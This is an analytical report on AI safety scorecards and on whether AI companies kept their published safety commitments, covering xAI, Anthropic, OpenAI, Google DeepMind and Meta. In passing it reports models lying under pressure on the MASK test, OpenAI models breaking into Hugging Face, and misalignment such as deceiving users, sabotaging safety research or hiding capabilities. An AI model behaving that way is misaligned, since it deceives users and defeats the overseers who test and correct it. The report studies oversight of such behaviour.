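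Some companies make their safety rules depend on their competitors. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make it possible to carry out a threat, so a Meta model doesn't cross it if a rival has already released a model that can do the same. Google DeepMind likewise compares its models with those that are widely available. Critics of such clauses fear that one careless release could lead other companies to lower their standards in turn. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that a company that keeps a fixed threshold may fall behind a less careful rival, while the danger reaches the public anyway.

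Uncertainty about which methods work is a good reason to let staff choose the method. A framework might, for example, promise to retest every model twice a year by whatever method staff consider best. But that uncertainty doesn't justify making a safety step optional. Discretion to skip steps does the most damage when a release is late and competitors are ahead, because managers are then most tempted to use it.

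### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all AI. The Summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Safety frameworks are only one of six domains, which contain 37 indicators between them:

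| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on public safety benchmarks | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Governance of risk | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential Safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling very advanced AI | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
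| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B (Anthropic) |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of the standing instructions given to a chatbot | B+ (Anthropic) |

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The staff sorted the evidence into grading sheets and gave them to a panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

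Reviewers graded the domains closest to their own fields. The sheets described an absolute standard for each grade, so in principle every company could have earned an A. The sheets set no weights for the indicators, so reviewers could give most weight to whatever they thought most important. The institute converted the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domains to get the overall grade.

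Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C overall, but its text gives a C+, probably because OpenAI's score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. That difference is too small to mean much.

Because the domains count equally, safety frameworks make up a sixth of the overall grade. The other five domains include some evidence that a company can't supply simply by writing a document, such as benchmark results and lawsuits over harm to users. The index is therefore broader than SaferAI's study but harder to interpret, because two companies with the same overall grade may have little in common. A buyer also can't use the grade to judge a particular product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out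 that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

### Other yardsticks

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose. They list 100 things a developer could make public, such as details of training data, computing power and how people use the model, and award a point for each one disclosed. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had also changed some of the items. IBM came first with 95. A developer with a high score has made its model easier to investigate, but the model may still be dangerous.

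AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, so its judgments are consistent, but no second person checks them for mistakes. He assesses what leading developers do to avert catastrophic risks, including their safety frameworks and the technical safety research they publish. The Future of Life Institute uses his list of that research for its Existential Safety domain and adds newer work itself, because he last updated the site in September 2025.

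In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. It grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, which cover whether the framework would work if the company followed it (credibility and robustness), whether the company is likely to follow it (feasibility, compliance and empowerment), and whether outsiders could check both (transparency and external scrutiny). Most scorecards miss the second group, which matters because a company may write an excellent rule but give nobody the staff or authority to enforce it.

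The GovAI researchers did not grade any companies themselves. They suggested that others could apply the rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts grade separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and then grade again. Stelling and colleagues object that a company graded on broad criteria such as "robustness" can learn that it has a problem but not what to change. Their own 65 criteria are much more specific, but a grader working through a long checklist can lose sight of whether the framework as a whole would work.

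### What the graders can't see

SaferAI grades whether a commitment is in the document and how fully the company spells it out. The graders don't test whether the measure would work. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, got 90% on external audit for promising a yearly audit by outsiders and some expert advice, and it would get the same mark if it hired a poor auditor.

The problem is clearest in the marks for culture. xAI scored 58% on these criteria, second only to Anthropic. It earned marks for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", for raising the possibility of a staff survey about future developments in AI, and for a policy to protect whistleblowers. The whistleblower policy is a real commitment, but the first two statements take little effort to write. The Future of Life Institute, which looked at more than the framework, reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team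 at xAI. Its evidence is also about eight months newer, so part of the contrast may come from changes at the company.

Even with a wider search, the institute says it can't verify individual claims by companies and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also left out how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Its survey helps fill gaps, but the answers come from the companies being graded.

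Both groups of graders know that their grades could be used for safetywashing. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because nobody checks whether companies keep the commitments that earn them marks. One of the institute's reviewers worried about companies that present their product as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Because Anthropic placed first in the index, an advertisement could truthfully say it was "ranked first for AI safety," but most readers would not guess that its grade was a C+.

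### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI scores Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. The Future of Life Institute ranks them the other way round, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- in its Safety Frameworks domain. The difference seems odd because the institute took that domain's indicators from SaferAI and also used evidence SaferAI had collected.

Part of the explanation is that the two frameworks earn almost the same marks on each scorecard. The four SaferAI scores average 21.25 out of 100 for Meta and 20.5 for Google DeepMind. The step from C- to C is about the smallest on the institute's scale.

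The gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is so narrow that the weights can decide their order. SaferAI gives each of its four headings 25%. Meta leads by one point on identifying risks, six on analysing them and three on governance, while Google DeepMind leads by seven on treating risks. If treating risks counted for a third of the total and the other three headings shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would score higher overall.

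The institute's reviewers could weigh the headings this way, and some of their comments suggest they did. They praised Google DeepMind for tying its safeguards to a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. They credited Meta with strong analysis of threats but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. SaferAI found the same strengths. It gave Google DeepMind the highest score of all twelve companies for specifying how well it must protect its models from theft, and Meta the highest for analysing how a risk could lead to harm. The two sets of graders may well have agreed about what the documents contain but disagreed about which parts matter most.

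SaferAI also graded earlier versions of the frameworks, as they stood in October 2025, while the institute's panel had evidence up to June 2026. By then Google DeepMind had extended its framework's coverage of manipulation, models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and models used inside the company. Meta had also published a fuller framework.

The panel also gave credit for things outside the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, so SaferAI would have had nothing to grade, but the panel gave both a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams and have signed public commitments. The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out which of these differences did most to reverse the order. A buyer choosing between Meta and Google DeepMind is better off ignoring both rankings and reading the comments on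 each heading.

Two scorecards place Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they share indicators and evidence. If SaferAI's list omits something important, both scorecards probably omit it too.

### Conflicts of interest

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and then ranked it third. The study discloses this connection. It could help G42 even if nobody cheated, because SaferAI's criteria come from its own earlier work on risk management, and a company that takes SaferAI's advice is likely to include what SaferAI later looks for.

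Readers can check how much this matters by recalculating the results from the published marks. Without G42, the median of the remaining eleven companies is still 18%. The score for combining everyone's best practice falls from 54% to about 52%, mainly because G42 is the only company with a dedicated risk committee at management level. The general findings therefore hold, although G42's third place deserves some caution. SaferAI's other safeguards are the published reasons for each mark and a review by two colleagues at SaferAI.

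The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades, and two of its indicators reward cooperation with its own projects. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The second indicator appears in the domain on information sharing. But a company could have good safety practices and still think the ban is a bad idea, and its refusal to sign would then be little evidence of how openly it shares information.

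As a safeguard, the institute leaves the grading to a panel whose members it says it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. Several panel members hold strong public views. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and on the Future of Life Institute website David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Experts can be expected to have opinions, and these don't make the grades wrong. But a strict panel would probably mark every company down, so the order of the companies, such as Anthropic's place above Mistral, is more reliable than the letter grades, such as Anthropic's C+.

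### Do graders agree with one another?

The usual way to test whether graders agree is to have two people grade the same documents separately and calculate how often their grades match, correcting for chance. Neither project has published such a figure. In their December methodology, Stelling and colleagues report "minimal substantial disagreement", but their reviewers were commenting on a colleague's written marks and reasons, and people who see someone else's answer first tend to move towards it.

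Comparing the two versions of the SaferAI study gives a partial check on how stable its scores are. Between December and March, the researchers changed about twenty of the 780 marks (65 criteria for each of twelve companies). Most moved by one step on the scale. For example, Meta's mark for its promise to halt development dropped from 75% to 50%, and OpenAI's rose from 25% to 50%. One mark moved further, with xAI falling from 75% to 25% on naming the people responsible for each risk. No company's total changed by more than one point, and the order stayed the same, though only one point separates Meta and Google DeepMind. The totals therefore seem fairly stable when one team reviews its own work, but this doesn't show that a second team would reach the same totals.

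The institute's grades are harder to check. Its report mentions that reviewers disagreed about the weaker companies. On governance, some found almost nothing to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. With so few reviewers, one person's view can change a grade. If four people graded a domain and one of them gave a B instead of a C, the average would rise by 0.25, which is most of the distance between a C- and a C. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers, so readers would know which grades were close calls.

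### Two defences of a low score

A company with a poor mark might reply that the field is young. Stelling and colleagues accept that it is, and readers can use their figures to see where this defence applies. If immaturity fully explained the poor marks, companies would do badly where nobody has yet worked out what to do, and reasonably well where they could copy other industries.

Companies can plausibly blame their low scores for risk analysis on the state of the science. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe, so companies have no method to copy. Even a company that combined everyone's best practice would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. But the widest gap is in governance, where the best combined practice would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees, risk officers and internal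 auditors for decades, so an AI company whose framework omits them can't blame the state of the science. The company may have decided against them, or it may have them and not mention them in its framework.

For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark belongs to a company outside the leading group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. This could mean that the leaders have something to learn. Or, as Stelling and colleagues also suggest, a company with weaker models may find it easy to make ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

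The other defence is that good practice may go unpublished or appear somewhere else. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also considered research papers and model cards (the reports that developers publish with their models). SaferAI dropped these sources because they favoured large companies that publish a lot, and because reporting one good test doesn't commit a company to repeating it. Those reasons are fair, but the ratings can now miss good practice that a framework doesn't promise. Google DeepMind got only 25% for reporting its risks to the public because its framework doesn't commit it to publishing system cards or similar assessments. Yet it does publish model cards, and the Future of Life Institute rated its risk reporting far above that of most companies, though slightly behind the other two leaders.

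Stelling and colleagues reply that they see little reason to keep a safety plan secret unless it contains sensitive details. They also note that some companies with small safety teams outscored companies with large ones. In their view, a safety team that can't get its practices into a public document may also have little say over risky decisions. This is plausible but speculative, because a cautious legal department could also keep those practices out of the document.

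The low score is fairest as a measure of what a company has committed to do. Google DeepMind could stop publishing model cards without breaking its framework, so SaferAI has good reason to withhold the marks, even though the company currently does more than it promises. xAI, by contrast, did less than it promised when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results.

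## Comparing companies' promises with what they did

SaferAI's scores measure what a company has promised. Outsiders can often check whether the company kept those promises, even without access to its systems, because keeping a promise may leave public evidence, such as a report, a test result or a delayed release.

### How the check works

To check whether a company kept a promise, a reviewer saves the promise's wording as of a given date, writes down what would count as keeping it, looks for public evidence, and records the company's response.

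The date matters because companies rewrite these documents. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. A critic who judged an earlier release by the new version would be applying a rule that OpenAI didn't have at the time. System cards change too. The change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI revised its account of the model's alignment tests six days after publication.

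A case at Google shows why the criterion needs care. Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies and has made several of the allegations in this section.

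When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also run further evaluations, which showed the update was safe. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, from which Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. But the passage Gallagher quotes commits Google to *doing* evaluations, and Google says it did them. Outsiders can't confirm or refute this, so whether Google kept its commitment is unknown.

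Where there is enough evidence for a verdict, it is usually one of these:

- **Broken:** the text in force required something, and the company didn't do it.
- **Openly revised:** the company changed the text, announced the change and then acted under the new version.
- **Too vague to judge:** nothing an outsider could observe would have contradicted the promise.

A customer should draw different conclusions from a broken rule, an openly revised rule and a vague promise, though critics sometimes call all three broken promises. A company that breaks a clear rule may break another. A company that revises its rules openly may be reliable, but the customer has to read the new rules. A vague promise gave the customer no information in the first place.

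### The White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept them.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and supported each score with a source and a quotation. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. The whole team discussed any disagreements.

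The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its commitment, or it may have kept it without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where eleven companies scored zero. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. But each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so those eleven companies could probably disclose more than they do.

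The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure fits the paper's other numbers. Three companies scored 66.7%, eleven scored zero, and the remaining two scored at most 33.3% each, so the average can be at most 16.7%.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial and attribute many of the disagreements to the wording of the commitments. But with yes-or-no scores that average near 50%, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Roughly corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gap of one or two indicators between companies, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

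High scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them passed automatically, as they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

The vaguest commitments, such as working on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", were almost impossible to fail, because Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the goal. Meta got its point on children for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make vague promises will therefore look better on a count of promises kept.

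A promise can also be empty because of its scope. The White House commitments that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. Read literally, they required nothing of a company whose next model was less powerful than GPT-4. In September, the White House changed the point of comparison for later signatories to each company's own most advanced model.

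Even a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, though both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fit the commitments better. If so, part of the score reflects what these companies would have done anyway.

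### Who kept the Seoul promise?

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is easier to check because it had a deadline. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025 (text reproduced in ETO Agora, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed that each framework would state the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and that the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

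Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR went through the published frameworks in December 2025 and listed which elements each contained. Its lists give these totals:

| Stage | Companies |
|---|---|
| Agreed to the commitments | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Included capability thresholds | 9 |
| Included thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

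The six companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR records only whether an element is present, so a weak halting condition counts as much as a strong one.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier index, lists six of the eight companies without a framework as having published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The index also listed NVIDIA as having no framework, but NVIDIA has since published one.

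The original signatories that published nothing by the Paris summit missed a stated deadline, which anyone could check by looking for the document, but judging the contents of a published framework is harder. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, had failed to meet every component of the promise. Ten months later, METR found thresholds and both halting conditions in Meta's framework. The two findings are compatible because The Midas Project checked for every component of the promise, while METR checked whether certain elements appeared at all.

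The signatories also wrote in the Seoul text that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes in public. This applies to the paragraphs on thresholds and halting, so a company can weaken its promise to halt and still claim to be honouring what it signed.

### Do system cards support their conclusions?

A company can publish the report it promised and still fail to show that its model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, built AISafetyClaims.org to check whether the test results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish support their conclusions about dangerous capabilities. He summarized his findings in 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

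Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the companies usually don't explain why their test results support the conclusion that a model isn't too dangerous. The models often appear to do well on the tests, especially those on biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI, for example, described some of its models, in a passage that METR quotes, as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". A reader would want to know what result would have put those models over the threshold. Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies' tests don't draw out everything the models can do, and that the companies share too little for outsiders to judge how much this lowers the results.

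OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supplies the missing step. It names three cybersecurity tests, describes the weaknesses of each, and explains that earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three, so OpenAI treated it as having High cyber capability, the level below Critical, although the company wasn't certain that the model had reached High. A reader can follow this reasoning and argue with it. But OpenAI was defending a cautious conclusion, so it only had to show that it couldn't rule the capability out. To call a model safe because it lacks a capability, a company has to rule that capability out, which is much harder.

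AISafetyClaims.org is one person's reading of reports from three companies. Stein-Perlman is modest about its importance, writing in the same post that he doesn't expect test results to affect companies' decisions much in practice and that he has no particular conclusion to draw.

The companies have also since changed their case for safety. A follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They rely instead on blocking misuse and on stopping extremists from stealing the model weights. Wang and colleagues found less public evidence on weight security than on any other commitment.

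A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, suggests that the problem goes beyond these companies. Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Thousands of developers of every size publish on Hugging Face, so these percentages can't simply be applied to OpenAI or Google.

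### xAI and the late model card

xAI released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025 without a model card. In Seoul the company had affirmed a commitment to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results.

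xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. The Seoul text sets no deadline, so xAI could argue that the card was merely late. But people need a report on a model's limitations when they decide whether to use it, and for six weeks they had none. It seems fairest to say that xAI broke the promise at launch and made up for it later.

xAI's safety framework was also late. The company met the Paris deadline with only a draft, which Gallagher says consisted largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months later. The fuller version omitted some of the draft's commitments, such as outside testing of safeguards (see the previous section).

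In its final framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it doesn't believe when a prompt pressures it. About a week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which Gallagher reports had a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a coding model that acts on its own arguably poses a greater risk of escaping control. Either way, a company that wants to exempt coding models should write the exemption into the rule in advance, and if xAI's framework contained no such exemption, the company broke its promise.

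This result was clear only because xAI had published a number. Counting only broken promises therefore penalises companies for being precise, so it helps to also report how many of their promises were testable.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what competitors were doing.

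Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

Gallagher quotes the reasons two senior people at Anthropic gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* it made no sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

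One objection to the new policy is that it releases Anthropic from its pledge to pause when competition is fierce, which is when the pledge is most needed. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't accept rules that reduce their returns. Anthropic can reply that a pause by one company may let a less careful one take the lead. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement by comparing the policy texts, because it depends on how competitors would react to a pause.

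If staff were under pressure to find that no threshold had been crossed, as Karnofsky's account suggests, the absence of a pause in the years before the change is weaker evidence that none was needed. The same problem arises whenever a company decides whether its own rule applies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two critics told Fortune that at least one of the models seemed to have met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). OpenAI gave no specific answer. Thirteen days after the article appeared, it determined that Astra might have reached that level.

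Anthropic openly revised its pause pledge by issuing a new version, and its staff publicly explained the reasons. A customer who chose Anthropic because of the original pledge has still lost the commitment they relied on, and an advertisement that cites that pledge today would be false.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". All four companies were among the six whose frameworks had contained all the Seoul elements in METR's December review.

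"Weakened or eliminated" covers different changes. OpenAI kept its rule on halting development, but in April 2025 it added its clause on adjusting safeguards in response to competitors. In the framework that METR reviewed, Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. METR found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework still had conditions for halting, so if Meta or Google DeepMind eliminated a pause commitment, it did so in 2026. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 suggests that weakened rules can still have some effect.

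### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, which California law has required it to follow since January 2026. OpenAI denies both accusations, and no regulator or court had ruled on either when the press reported them.

The first concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that, under the Preparedness Framework, this classification also required safeguards against misalignment, where a model deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place.

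OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards apply only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had set out this reading in the system card published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also said that the model hadn't shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

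Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It doubted the finding on autonomy because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

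OpenAI's judgments about the model's cyber capability and autonomy are hard to reconcile. It had no definitive evidence about cyber capability, so it assumed the worst and applied the High safeguards. It has acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy either. It relied on substitute tests and treated the lack of demonstrated autonomy as sufficient reason to leave out the misalignment safeguards. Had it been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply those safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

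OpenAI broke the rule if it was clear, as Calvin says. If the rule was ambiguous, as OpenAI says, then OpenAI wrote a promise too vague to judge on this point. The explanation in the system card doesn't count as an open revision, because OpenAI published it at the same time as the model it excused.

The second accusation, from September 2026, concerns OpenAI's newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. According to Forlini, OpenAI promises in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each. But it published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

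OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with particular regulations.

OpenAI's wording is looser than Forlini's summary suggests. In the framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. It has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to publish. OpenAI says it documents the results of its assessments in a model report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches, but it does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model.

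This weakens the accusation about missing tiers. The promise to publish details of the assessments is firmer, and the accusation is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence in the alignment section of Astra's system card. In its change log, OpenAI warns that not observing failures doesn't prove the model is reliable across settings. It is debatable whether the alignment section counts as "details" of a loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI could settle the argument by stating which tier Astra is in, or why it considered a tier impracticable.

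### When one company has two frameworks

OpenAI's two frameworks cover different levels of harm. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it could cover a danger that is too small for the Preparedness Framework.

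OpenAI reported on Astra under the older framework. A reader who wants the tiers has to convert the ratings, which works for only some of the risks:

| Risk | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework | Can a reader convert the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | High and Critical levels | Yes. Tier 3 has almost the same definition as Critical, so Astra appears to be in Tier 3 |
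| Chemical and biological weapons | Three tiers, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons | High and Critical levels | Mostly. Tier 2 has almost the same definition as High |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | No such category, though it tracks AI self-improvement | No |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers yet | Not tracked | No |

A company with two safety frameworks can answer a complaint about one by pointing to the other. It may have good reason to keep both, one for regulators and one for its own, more ambitious practices, which is how OpenAI presented its two frameworks in May. But a checker needs to decide in advance which document contains the promise, because a report under one doesn't prove that the company followed the other.

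Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. Shortly before the Californian law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the legal document much thinner because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If a salesperson called Anthropic's framework detailed and legally binding, each description would be true of one document, but a customer might not realise that they were different documents.

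### When keeping the promise isn't enough

Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because she thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. The finding would be correct, but readers would learn little from it about how dangerous Anthropic's models are.

xAI's threshold for lying shows the problem in numbers. After Grok Code Fast 1, the company released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which had a dishonesty rate of 49% on MASK. That is just under the limit of 50%, so xAI kept its promise. A customer who heard only that the model had met xAI's honesty threshold would probably not guess that it had lied in nearly half of the test.

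## Outside testers and auditors with access to the systems

Critics who compare a company's promises with its public record soon reach questions that only files inside the company can answer. Google says it ran further evaluations on its updated Deep Think mode, for instance, but outsiders can't check. Some AI companies have started to let outsiders in. People often call the result "independent testing", a phrase that covers four different activities:

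| Activity | Access the outsider needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests on a model | The model, preferably with its safety filters switched off | The model can do a particular dangerous thing | Whether a better tester would get more out of it |
| Reviewing the developer's own tests | The unredacted report, further results, answers from staff | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Whether the developer left something out |
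| Auditing compliance with a framework | Internal reports, records of decisions, staff interviews | Whether the company did what its framework requires | Whether the framework is any good |
| Investigating an incident | Logs, transcripts and the staff involved | What happened, and perhaps why | Anything outside the agreed scope |

A company can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Testing a model

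A tester who fails to get a model to write a working cyberattack hasn't ruled the ability out, because a more skilled tester, or the same one with another month, might succeed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest how to word a negative result. The tester states that in three weeks of using the model through an API (the connection programmers use), they found no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A marketing department would probably shorten this to "independently tested for cyber risks".

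Most testers also have less access than they need. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. With that access, safety filters hide some of what the model can do, but someone who stole the model could run it without the filters. Developers sometimes leave the testers' methods, or even the testers' names, out of their system cards, so readers can't follow up.

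A correct test result can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it happens. The tester may examine the company's safest model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help with them once it can use other software over a long task. The company may protect its stored model weights poorly even if it guards its public product well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

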